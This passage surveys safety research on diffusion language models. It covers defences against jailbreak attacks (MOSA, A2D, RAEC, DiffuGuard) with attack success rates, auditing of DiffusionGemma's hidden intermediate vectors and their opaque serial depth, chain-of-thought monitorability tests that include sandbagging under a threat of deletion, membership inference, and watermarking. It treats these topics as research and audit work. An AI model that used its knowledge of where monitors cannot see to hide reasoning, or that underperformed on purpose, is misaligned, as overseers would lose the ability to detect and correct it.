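The reward is the refusal's score minus the harmful sentence's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. For example, if five refusal tokens each have a probability of 0.5 at their best positions and five harmful tokens each have 0.1 at theirs, the reward before the penalty is 5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 8. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

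Xie and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the middle. They fixed a short piece of text in advance at one of five places in LLaDA's reply, and the replies were more harmful the later the text was placed. They also found that prompts had little effect on what the model wrote in the middle, which they attribute to its tendency to write in sequence. Over 32 steps, the average position of newly written tokens rose almost linearly for both harmless and adversarial prompts. Dream and a third model, MMaDA, showed the same tendency, which agrees with the writing orders that Zhong and colleagues measured.

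MOSA reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on the AdvBench requests from 73 to 7 per cent. The same training aimed at the start of the reply reduced the rate only to 30 per cent, and this comparison is the best evidence for MOSA's design. Scores on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 32.8 to 30.4 per cent on HumanEval. Some replies still began to comply and then became incoherent once the refusal appeared. The judges did not count these as successful attacks, but a user would still see the compliant opening.

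### Does the middle matter most?

Xie and colleagues used different phrases at the start and in the middle, so their test with fixed text doesn't establish that the middle matters most. The wording could explain the difference as well as the position could. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed the same refusal sentence at various points in base models' replies, counted the harmful answers, and got the opposite result.

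| Model | No refusal | At the start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B base | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream-7B base | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The refusal worked best at the start, but it still halved LLaDA's harmful answers three-quarters of the way through. The reverse test on safety-trained models also had its largest effect at the start.

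MOSA can still be a good method even if its explanation is wrong. LLaDA had already learned to refuse in its first words, so more training there may have helped less. A refusal in the middle of a response gives the model another chance to stop after a bad opening.

### Which assumption survives a change of settings?

A2D makes no assumption about the order in which a model writes, and its developers tested it with five orders. For the attack whose success rate varied most with order, the rate against LLaDA with A2D was 8.8 per cent from right to left, 12.5 with confidence ranking, 18.1 in random order and 22.5 from left to right. Without A2D, the rates were 71 to 77 per cent. A2D therefore still protects the model when the order changes, but the attack succeeds more than twice as often from left to right as from right to left.

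Order can matter even more without A2D. One attack on Dream succeeded 49.4 per cent of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 11.9 per cent in random order. It never succeeded from right to left, but only because Dream wrote almost nothing except end-of-text tokens, so a perfect safety score can come from a setting in which the model is useless.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiffuGuard* that confidence ranking is a weakness because it discards refusal words that are slightly less probable than compliant ones. Random order lowered the success of one set of adversarial prompts on LLaDA from 24.0 to 20.7 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.7 to 63.9 per cent. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, random order made LLaDA slightly safer against one attack and slightly less safe against another.

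MOSA depends more on the settings. The argument for it holds only if the model writes roughly in sequence, which confidence ranking encourages and random order does not. Block length could matter too. With blocks of 32 tokens, the model finishes the opening before it reaches most of the window from 20 to 60, while with a single block of 128 it can write the refusal at any time. Random order might help MOSA by putting the refusal in place early. But the main experiments don't test this, so a deployer who changes the order can't rely on them as evidence that MOSA works, though it may still protect the model.

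The reported averages of about 7 per cent for both methods on LLaDA aren't comparable, because the attacks and judges differ. Even with the same attack and the same set of requests, Jeung and colleagues report a success rate of 82.1 per cent for LLaDA without added training, while Wang and colleagues report 8.6 per cent. The judge, the length of the reply and the sampler could each explain part of the gap. A refusal rate in a developer's model card is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

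### Defences in the sampler

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. In 98 per cent of the replies that turned out unsafe, they found refusal words among LLaDA's top predictions, but the sampler wrote one into the text in only 4.1 per cent. The 98 per cent figure probably overstates how close the model came to refusing, since their list of refusal words includes "but", "information" and "provide".

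The RAEC sampler checks the first eight positions during the first eight steps. If refusal words have a higher total probability than compliant words at a position for three steps in a row, and that total exceeds a low threshold, RAEC commits the most likely refusal word there. On the HarmBench requests, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent for LLaDA and from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent for Dream, with almost no change in accuracy on GSM8K. On another set of requests, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent.

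DiffuGuard adds randomness to the confidence ranking in the early steps, then checks the model's activations after the first block. If the check fails, it masks part of the block again and forbids the tokens that were there. According to its abstract, average attack success over four models fell from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent, but that includes the effect of a safety reminder added to the prompt. With DiffuGuard alone the rate was 27.8 per cent, and with the reminder alone it was about 33. To run the check, a deployer would also first have to extract the underlying request from the rest of the prompt. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) presents another defence of this kind and tests it against attacks made for diffusion models as well as ordinary adversarial prompts.

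### Tokens per step

None of the main experiments on A2D, MOSA, RAEC or DiffuGuard compares refusals at different numbers of tokens per step, so they leave open whether refusals hold when a model writes many tokens per step. Jeung and colleagues vary the order in which tokens are generated and the length of the reply, and find that A2D keeps attack success low at every length they test.

A2D should work well with parallel sampling when the model is certain that it should refuse. The end-of-text tokens don't depend on one another, so a sampler can write them all in one step. When the model is uncertain, sampling each position separately can mix refusing with answering, though that choice concerns the whole reply. Suppose the model gives refusing a probability of 0.9 and the sampler draws 20 tokens at once. Each token has a 90 per cent chance of being end-of-text, but all 20 will be only 12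 per cent of the time. On average two stray words would appear, which may do no harm. At a probability of 0.5, about ten positions would hold part of an answer, and later steps would build on them. Taking the most probable token at each position avoids the mixture at 0.9, but at 0.5 the result would depend on small differences in probability.

RAEC depends directly on the number of steps. DiffusionGemma averages 12 steps per block, so RAEC's eight-step window would cover two-thirds of them, and much of the reply could be in place before a refusal word had led for three steps. DiffusionGemma is also a uniform-state model, so results from LLaDA and Dream may not apply to it at all.

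## Reading the intermediate states of a diffusion model

A refusal rate measures what a model does with certain prompts, but not how it arrives at its replies. To learn that, developers of left-to-right models rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A monitor, usually another language model, checks this text for signs of cheating or misuse. A diffusion model can also write a chain of thought, but it revises the text many times before anyone sees it, and some diffusion models pass extra information from one revision to the next.

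Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how much of this process an auditor can follow in DiffusionGemma, and published their results in June 2026, the month of the model's release. They distinguish three properties:

- Variable transparency: whether people can understand snapshots of the model's computation, such as the half-written text after step 5.
- Algorithmic transparency: whether people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.
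- Monitorability: how well a monitor can infer facts about the model's behavior from what it writes, such as whether it relied on a hint.

A model can have variable transparency without algorithmic transparency. Similarly, someone who sees a photograph of a chessboard after every tenth move may understand each position but not be able to work out the moves in between.

### The canvas and the vectors passed between steps

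DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion of them for any one token. It works on a block of 256 positions, which its developers call a canvas. Each position starts with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model reads the prompt once, from left to right, and stores the results. In each step, every position can use those results and all the other positions on the canvas, before and after it.

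Because the sampler replaces every token it doesn't accept with a random one, the canvas alone would lose the model's predictions for those positions. The model therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position, which is an average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by probability:

s = Σ p(v) · e(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and e(v) is its embedding. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, it passes on the vector 0.6 · e(8) + 0.4 · e(9). In the next step, a small network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token now on the canvas. All the vectors are zero in the first step. The parameter counts in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* imply that each vector has about 2,800 numbers.

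A position can therefore hold a random word such as "teapot" while its vector carries the model's actual prediction, which an auditor who read only the canvas would miss.

After the last step, the model outputs the most likely token at each position. It then processes the finished text from left to right, as it did the prompt, and starts the next canvas with new random tokens and zero vectors, so only the text carries over from one canvas to the next.

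### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through a state people can read. Each operation in the chain needs the result of the one before. Similarly, a person adding a long column of figures does little work between readable points if they write down every subtotal, and much more if they write down only the total.

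A left-to-right model writes a readable token after every pass, so its opaque serial depth is roughly that of a single pass. DiffusionGemma's depth depends on whether the vectors count as readable. Engels and colleagues used an automatic tool to calculate upper limits on the depth for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper limit | Compared with Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
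| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable vectors | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The model performs the same computation in both DiffusionGemma rows. If people can't read the vectors, the chain runs through all 48 steps. If they can, the chain breaks after every step, and only one step counts. The fall from 28.6 to 1.1 therefore comes from assuming that people can read the vectors, which needs its own evidence.

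The figure of 28.6 is also a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. Engels and colleagues estimate that its usual depth is about a third of the worst case, which would be nine or ten times Gemma 4's.

### Can people read the vectors?

Engels and colleagues tested how much of each vector the model needs by removing most of the vector's content and rerunning mathematics, code and science benchmarks. At each position, they kept the original probabilities of only the most probable tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

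Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.60, "9" 0.25 and "12" 0.10, and spreads the last 0.05 unevenly over thousands of other tokens. A threshold of 0.03 keeps those three probabilities and makes all the other tokens equally likely, which erases any pattern hidden in their probabilities.

The model scored as well as it did with full vectors when Engels and colleagues used a threshold of 0.03, and also when they instead kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores. On these benchmarks, then, the model does not need the fine detail in its vectors. However, the restricted vectors still contain the exact weights of the remaining tokens, and those weights could in principle carry information.

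Engels and colleagues then checked whether the remaining tokens make sense to a reader. They had the model answer 800 real user prompts, with 48 steps per canvas and no early stopping, and compared the tokens in the vectors with the final text. A token counted as explained if it met one of these conditions:

- It matched the final token at its own position.
- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
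- It was among the 50 nearest neighbors, by embedding, of one of those final tokens.

At the threshold of 0.03, more than 85 per cent of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. Chance can't account for this, because the three conditions cover at most 1,071 of about 262,000 tokens, and a token picked at random would pass about 0.4 per cent of the time.

When the analysis included the eight most probable tokens, many remained unexplained, especially in the late steps. By then the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven are close to arbitrary. Running all 48 steps produces more unexplained tokens, since the model would normally have stopped much earlier. These tokens are probably noise, and the benchmark results with the threshold suggest that the model doesn't need them. But Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden reasoning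 in them.

An explained token is also not necessarily harmless. Digits probably have similar embeddings, so a "9" that later becomes an "8" would count as explained, although an auditor might want to know that the answer changed. Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest in their summary of the work, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), that the unexplained tokens may be readable too, for example as steps in the model's reasoning. An auditor would have good reason to look at those tokens. In the paper itself, they concede that the argument for readable vectors "is not airtight", because a label such as "interpretable" could hide deceptive reasoning.

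### An independent test of the vectors

*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, an independent follow-up on the Alignment Forum, supports the main result with some exceptions. When the researchers repeated the restriction experiment, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They suspected this happened because the restricted vectors were unlike anything in its training.

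They therefore tried a gentler sampler, with up to 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures, and an entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1. This prevented most of the loops, and the model kept most of its accuracy even with only the top token at each position, so the benchmark problems don't seem to require more than one candidate per position. But the gentler sampler also gives the model more passes to exchange information through ordinary tokens, which makes this weaker evidence about the fast settings Google recommends.

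The researchers also looked for tasks in which the less probable tokens do matter. They asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it answered "G, J". Partway through another run, they raised the probability of "H" at the first position, but not above that of "G". In the next step, the model changed the second letter from "J" to "K", which is three places after "H", even though "H" never became the most probable first letter.

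The effect also appeared more often than chance would predict when they raised several letters at once, but not when the task was multiplication or taking an absolute value. The researchers think a shift along the alphabet is unusually easy for the model because a single linear operation can move every candidate by the same amount.

They conclude that DiffusionGemma sometimes uses the vectors to carry several candidates, but found no computation in them that was both complex and unreadable. An auditor would still have to read more than the top tokens to see the "H".

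### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Most monitors read only the finished text. Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025, in which a monitor reads the model's chain of thought and answer. The tests are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the answer, the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning.
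- Process tests use problems that every solution must approach in one of a few known ways, such as by a certain theorem. The monitor should find evidence of one of them.
- Outcome tests use situations in which the result reveals what the model did. In one, the model has to answer a question about a chart after the researchers have removed the image, so any claim to have read the chart is false.

Only six of the 12 datasets allowed a comparison, and on those the two models were about equally monitorable. In five of the others, the change to the prompt had too little effect on at least one model, so the monitor had nothing to detect. In the sixth, the missing-chart test, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

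Leaving these datasets out was reasonable, but they include the cases closest to deception. One tests whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers when threatened with deletion for showing dangerous knowledge. Another tests whether advice changes with the user's demographic group. The six remaining datasets mostly concern hints and methods for solving science and mathematics problems, so they provide no evidence about how visible deliberate deception would be.

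DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor. With reasoning of equal length, it might have been easier to monitor than Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues couldn't check this because developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning.

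The number of canvases is a confounder that may favor DiffusionGemma. According to the technical report, the model writes an average of 5,647 tokens on GPQA, the science questions used in several of these tests. That is about 22 canvases, and only text passes between them, so at that scale the model works much like a left-to-right one. The model has more room to reason without leaving text behind when a problem fits on one canvas. Engels and colleagues list monitorability within a single canvas as an open problem.

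### The order of events within a canvas

Algorithmic transparency is harder to achieve. When a left-to-right model writes a word, an auditor knows that only the text before it could have influenced the choice. In a diffusion model, a word near the end can determine one near the beginning, which may then change the words near the end again.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each step in 600 runs. They mistakenly call DiffusionGemma a masked model, but that doesn't affect the recordings. They measured how closely the order of acceptance followed left-to-right, using a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for tokens accepted together. The average was between 0.43 and 0.60 on mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended instructions, well short of strict left-to-right writing, and close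 to zero on JSON.

Even a complete log of the steps doesn't give an auditor the full order of the tokens. On mathematics, code and open-ended instructions, the sampler accepted an average of 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and the log can't show which of them influenced which others. Across 600 runs, the sampler also reversed itself 4,524 times, about 7.5 times per run, by dropping tokens it had already accepted. Only 220 runs had no such reversals, and the final text doesn't show where reversals occurred.

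The technical report overstates the evidence when it cites both studies as showing that the vectors preserve the model's "algorithmic transparency". Asaria and colleagues studied the order of the tokens, not the vectors. Engels, McDougall and colleagues mainly show variable transparency, and they say in their summary that they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable left-to-right models.

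Engels and colleagues illustrate the difference with case studies, each based on a small number of examples. They don't know how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use.

### Length and structure before content

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model had not yet settled on the words, but at every position beyond 55 it already gave a probability of almost 1 to the padding token, which fills the space after a reply. The finished reply was 50 tokens long.

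The padding probabilities give an estimate of the length at any step:

expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i. If the first 40 positions have a padding probability of 0, the next 20 have 0.5 and the rest have 1, the expected length is 40 + 10 = 50 tokens. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate after one step closely tracked the final length, and by step 2 it was almost exact.

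An auditor can't tell from the final text whether the model stopped because it had covered the subject or because it had fixed the length before choosing the content. If a summary of a medicine's risks omits one, the intermediate states might show that there was never room for it.

When asked for a Python function, DiffusionGemma first wrote the outer structure, such as the function's name, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments that come before the loop. An auditor might read a comment at the top of the function as the plan behind the code, even though the model wrote the comment last.

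### An answer that changes after later reasoning

Another test prompted DiffusionGemma to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and to put the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence. The squares of 21 to 28 give a count of 8, and including 400 would make it 9, so the change may reflect a different reading of "between".

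The technical report has a clearer example, the calculation 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9². When asked to give the answer first, Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and then added a correction to −25. DiffusionGemma's predictions for the answer went from −1 to −15 to −25 in five steps, and the only answer in its final text was −25.

Gemma 4's mistake remains on the page, so a reader can see that its first guess was unreliable. DiffusionGemma's reply shows a correct answer followed by correct reasoning, with no sign that the model started with the same wrong answer. The reader also can't tell that the reasoning effectively came first, because the same text could result if the model had known the answer from the start and added the explanation afterwards.

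### Answers that lock in early

Engels and colleagues found that the model sometimes settles on an early answer and the words around it before it has finished the reasoning, and then fails to correct them. This was common when a new answer would have shifted all the later words by one position, but it also happened when no words had to move. The researchers suggest that the model can correct an answer only if it stays uncertain about that answer for long enough. This matches the theory of revision, in which the surrounding words can keep a word from changing.

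The independent follow-up measured how much answers depend on the reasoning by replacing part of the model's reasoning with random tokens at every step and counting how often the answer changed. For harder problems, the answer changed more often and also settled later in normal runs. The model tended to settle the reasoning first when the answer depended heavily on it; otherwise, it usually settled the answer first and filled in the reasoning around it.

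An auditor who sees only the final text would miss this difference. A wrong answer followed by a faulty argument looks like a reasoning error, and a developer might try to fix it by training the model to reason better. If the model settled on the answer before it wrote the argument, that training would address the wrong problem. The auditor could check a log of the steps to see which came first, although the order doesn't prove that one caused the other.

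The model's confidence is only a partial guide to such errors. Asaria and colleagues divided runs on school arithmetic into thirds by the model's entropy when the sampler accepted the tokens. Every answer was right in the third with the lowest entropy, compared with 62 per cent in the third with the highest. They found no such relation on factual questions.

### Two candidate sentences at once

In the test with square numbers, before its top prediction became 9, DiffusionGemma gave probability to both a one-digit and a two-digit answer. At step 3, the two versions were about equally likely, and the most likely two-digit answer was 12. A two-digit answer takes one more position, so every later word had two possible places, and the vectors carried both versions of the sentence. By step 4, only the one-digit version remained.

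Engels and colleagues call this "sequence smearing". They also found a simpler version with single words. When the model wrote a function that checks brackets, it predicted the word "bracket" at many neighboring positions before settling on one position.

In these examples, the candidates differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues had no convincing case of two sentences with different meanings, but the follow-up seems to contain one. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model began with "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while "All for one and one for all" gained probability in the vectors and replaced it after a few steps. When the researchers removed the second sentence's words from the vectors, the model didn't switch.

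The final text contains only the sentence the model settled on. Suppose a bank's model kept "approved" and "declined" almost equally probable until the last step, and then chose "approved". The letter would be the same as if "approved" had been nearly certain throughout, so the bank would not know from the letter how close the decision was.

Reading the intermediate states helps only partly. The vectors hold only a separate distribution for each position, so they don't record which words belong together, as in the Harry Potter example. A reader can easily reassemble familiar phrases, but might struggle to reassemble two similar arguments about a loan.

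### A digit that disappears

The clearest loss of information occurred in a number puzzle. The model had to continue a series in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the Fibonacci series, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need the 3 to compute the next term, 8 + 13 = 21.

DiffusionGemma often solved this by writing the 3, working out the following terms, and then replacing the 3 with "Gold". Sometimes, though, "Gold" stayed in second or third place and never replaced the digit, which may be another case of lock-in.

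The calculation used a token that the final text doesn't contain. A left-to-right model can also do some work in its activations, but it can't write a token, use it and then delete it. In this case, an auditor can easily work out the missing digit from the instructions. But if a model used the name of an applicant's neighborhood to write a credit assessment and then replaced it with a neutral phrase, an auditor couldn't work out the name from the final text. Engels and colleagues saw nothing of this kind, but they note that monitoring could in principle require access to the intermediate states.

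A diffusion model that fills a canvas of 256 positions over 12 steps makes 3,072 predictions. A monitor of the intermediate states would therefore have to read at least 12 times as much as the final text, and more if it looked at several candidates per position. Engels and colleagues didn't build a monitor of this kind.

### What carries over to other diffusion models

Some of these results depend on design choices that other developers may not make. DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of token embeddings, so they tend to stay close to something people can read. A model that passed raw activations from step to step would not have this tendency. The follow-up mentions CODI, a language model that reasons in vectors that are not clearly mixtures of tokens.

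The intermediate states of standard masked models such as LLaDA and Dream are easier to read. As *One Block Ahead* points out, a half-finished block passes on only its revealed tokens, so the state between steps is ordinary text with gaps. Without remasking, such a model also can't write a 3 and later replace it. But adding soft tokens, or DMax's blends of token and mask, brings back vectors like DiffusionGemma's, and the developer would have to test whether those are readable.

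The problem of order affects any model that fills positions in parallel and out of sequence, whether it starts from masks or random tokens, because a later word can determine an earlier one. Canvas size also matters, because long reasoning has to pass through text many times on a canvas of 256 positions but could fit entirely on one of several thousand.

Because DiffusionGemma was made from Gemma 4, auditors may also be able to reuse tools built for the original model. The follow-up tested probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. Probes trained on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, largely worked on DiffusionGemma without retraining, and so did steering directions. Wang and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders could be reused in a similar way for two versions of Dream. These results give little reason to expect the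 same of a diffusion model trained from scratch, which has no left-to-right original.

It is also uncertain whether the vectors would stay readable after heavy reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results. DiffusionGemma's vectors are still readable after a moderate amount, which it received in the phase that taught it to write in fewer steps. That phase lowered the entropy of its predictions, which moves each vector closer to the embedding of a single token and may have made the vectors easier to read. It also cut the length of the outputs almost by half, which leaves less text to monitor.

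Engels and colleagues warn that extensive training on outcomes alone could make the vectors much more opaque. If a model got better results by storing information in small probabilities, rewarding the final answer would reinforce that behavior. They tested only the released model, so their results don't show whether its vectors became more or less readable during training.

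## Auditing through probabilities and watermarks

An auditor may have access only to a model's probabilities or its finished texts, not its intermediate states. With a left-to-right model, the auditor can multiply the probabilities of a text's tokens to get the probability that the model writes that text. A diffusion model has no single probability for a text, because that probability depends on the sampler as well as the weights.

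### One text, several probabilities

In the Harry Potter example, the probability that a model with exact predictions writes "Harry Potter" depends on the sampler, even though the weights stay the same. It is 0.7 if the sampler draws one word at a time, 0.49 if it draws both words in one parallel step, and 1 if it always takes the top tokens.

*Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) compares a parallel sampler with an exact one that fills the same groups of positions but draws the tokens within each group one after another. The exact sampler needs one pass per token. The probability it assigns to a text doesn't depend on the grouping, but the parallel sampler's does, and the two probabilities can differ enormously. In their study of generation order, Zhang and colleagues built an artificial source whose blocks of bits almost always have the right parity. Even with exact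 per-position distributions, the parallel sampler produced the wrong parity in about half its blocks. The KL divergence, averaged over the sampler's own texts, exceeded 70 nats (units like bits, but with natural logarithms), so a typical text from the parallel sampler was about 10³⁰ times as probable under that sampler as under the source.

With a trained model, the order in which it fills in the words also matters. Suppose an imperfect model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.7 and "Potter" 0.6 when both words are masked, but completes either title correctly once it sees one word.

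| How the sampler writes | Exact model | Imperfect model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right to left | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| One word at a time, random order | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Both words at once | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Both at once, top tokens only | 1 | 1 |

Any joint distribution would give the same result in both directions, so the imperfect model's predictions fit no joint distribution. All five masked models that Sana and colleagues tested in their study of Glauber dynamics were inconsistent in this way, and the larger version of BERT was more inconsistent than the smaller one. GPT-2, a left-to-right model, passed the same test exactly because it defines a joint distribution by construction.

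They also criticize a common shortcut, the pseudo-log-likelihood, which masks each token in turn, leaves all the others visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. In the Harry Potter example, each word is certain given the other, so "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" both get a perfect score, even though one is more than twice as common as the other.

### The evidence lower bound

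The usual stand-in for the likelihood is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Consider a sampler that writes one token at a time in a random order σ. The probability that it writes the text x is an average over orders, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

log p(x) = log [ average over σ of ∏ p(x_σ(j) | tokens written earlier) ]

≥ average over σ of Σ log p(x_σ(j) | tokens written earlier)

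The last line is the ELBO. For the imperfect model, the random-order sampler writes "Harry Potter" with probability 0.65, while the ELBO corresponds to a probability of √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.648.

Equivalently, the auditor can hide a random number of the text's n tokens, from one to all of them, average the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, and multiply by n. The ELBO is the average of this result over every number of hidden tokens and every choice of which to hide. A text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ possible masks, so in practice the auditor estimates the average from a random sample of them.

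The ELBO is exact for the exact model, because writing the two words in either order gives 0.7. But it is wrong for the sampler that writes both words at once, which gives 0.49. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) points out that the bound matches a sampler that writes one token at a time in random order. Products usually rank positions by confidence instead and write several tokens per step.

A version of the bound for a fixed number of steps comes closer. *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes it as a sum with one term per step, each comparing the model's step with the true reverse of the corruption process. With a single step, it gives 0.49 for "Harry Potter". It still assumes that the positions are random, so it doesn't describe confidence ranking either. An auditor can use an ELBO to compare how well two models predict a text, but not to claim that a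 deployed system will write a given sentence less than once in a million replies.

### Membership tests

A membership test uses such scores to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' letters may want to know whether an outsider could tell whose letters it used. The test usually compares the model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made a letter's hidden words much easier to predict, the letter was probably in the data.

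The result of a membership test depends on which words the tester hides. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, scored scientific texts with 100 random masks each. A text's score varied across masks with a standard deviation of about 0.10, while the average gap between training texts and other texts was about 0.06.

Their test, SAMA, therefore masks the text at 16 levels, from 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. At each level, it draws 128 random groups of ten hidden tokens and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts the group better than the original does. It ignores the size of the improvement, because predictions of a few specialist terms can improve greatly in any text on the subject. The final score gives more weight to the lighter masks, where the signal is cleaner.

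The standard measure of such a test is the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5. On LLaDA, SAMA reached 0.85 for scientific papers and 0.88 for code, but only 0.66 for posts from a technology forum. Tests that used only the fine-tuned model's loss scored close to 0.5 on papers and forum posts.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) chooses more carefully which words to hide. It found that the signal is strongest at words that are hard for the original model to predict, such as a name it couldn't have guessed. Its test uses one pass to find the hardest words, then hides them together and scores them with one pass of each model. With three passes in total, it reached a mean AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream over six kinds of text. SAMA used 32 passes on the same texts and reached 0.819 and 0.851.

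A test with a high AUC can still make many false accusations. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts outside the training data, JUMP found between 10 and 80 per cent of LLaDA's training texts, depending on the kind of text, and about 47 per cent on average. If an auditor checked 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 47 and wrongly flag about 99.

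*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (K, 2026) trains a classifier mainly on how the loss rises across four levels of masking. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the classifier reached a mean AUC of 0.878 and found 27.4 per cent of training texts at a 1 per cent false positive rate. It learned from texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data. A version that learned from three substitute models instead reached 0.858. This result doesn't show that the method works on unfamiliar kinds of text. K describes the substitutes' data as coming from unrelated domains, but the set-up pools texts from all six test domains.

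K's measurements also cast doubt on SAMA's assumption that fine-tuning leaves the loss on other texts roughly unchanged. The loss fell by 1.39 to 2.12 nats on other texts from the same domain, compared with 2.19 to 2.75 on the training texts. An auditor therefore needs similar texts that were certainly not in the training data to set the threshold.

These results give little reason to expect success with pretraining data. The best tests need the model as it was just before it saw the data, and a pretrained model has no useful earlier version. When Jun and No gave their test only the fine-tuned model, the test's AUC fell to 0.609 on LLaDA and 0.638 on Dream. They had also fine-tuned each model on just 1,000 documents, whereas LLaDA's pretraining covered 2.3 trillion tokens, so a single document probably left a much fainter trace in pretraining. K cites a 2024 finding by Duan and colleagues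 that standard tests largely fail on pretraining data for left-to-right models. Finding no sign of a book in a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use the book.

### Green lists

A watermark helps determine whether a text came from a particular model. The developer hides a statistical pattern in the model's word choices, and anyone with the secret key can look for it.

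The most common scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, works as follows:

1. Before each token, the sampler combines the key with the preceding token or tokens to select a "green list", often a quarter of the vocabulary.
2. It adds a number δ to the raw score of every green token, which makes these tokens more likely.
3. The detector rebuilds the lists from the finished text and counts the green tokens.

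If k of n tokens are green and the lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (k − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

In a text of 275 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 69 tokens would be green by chance. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detection threshold is 86 green tokens.

Diffusion models often write a token before the preceding tokens that should determine its green list. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, Kim, An and Han (2026) used the two preceding tokens as context and found that, in LLaDA's default order, part of that context was still masked for 39 per cent of tokens. The sampler could watermark only the other tokens, but the signal is then weak. In tests with random order and one preceding token as context, this approach caught 63 per cent of LLaDA's texts and 49 per cent of Dream's at a 1 per cent false positive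 rate.

### Averaging over the undecided context

Those tests come from Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, who repaired the scheme by using the model's predictions for the missing words. Suppose the previous word is still masked, and the model predicts "strong" with probability 0.7 and "weak" with 0.3. If "tea" is green after "strong" but not after "weak", it gets 70 per cent of the usual push. The sampler also favors words that are likely to make the next word green. With one preceding token as context, the rule is

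new probability of v ∝ p(v) · e^(δ·(a + b))

where a is the probability that v is green, given the predictions for the previous token, and b is the probability that the next token will be on the green list that v selects.

These calculations treat neighboring words as independent. An error from this assumption weakens the watermark but can't cause a false alarm, because the detector uses only the finished text.

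With δ = 4, the method detected 99 per cent of watermarked texts at a 1 per cent false positive rate, for both LLaDA (275 tokens on average) and Dream (213 tokens). It needed only about 50 tokens to match the detection rate that the simple approach reached with about 350. However, the watermark raised LLaDA's typical perplexity from 4.8 to 6.7 and lowered its average on six benchmarks from 59.4 to 56.0 per cent. Dream's benchmark average barely changed.

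Detection stayed strong until about 30 per cent of the words were deleted or replaced. Paraphrasing the text, or translating it into Chinese and back, weakened the signal more, although using longer texts restored some of it.

### The improvements of 2026

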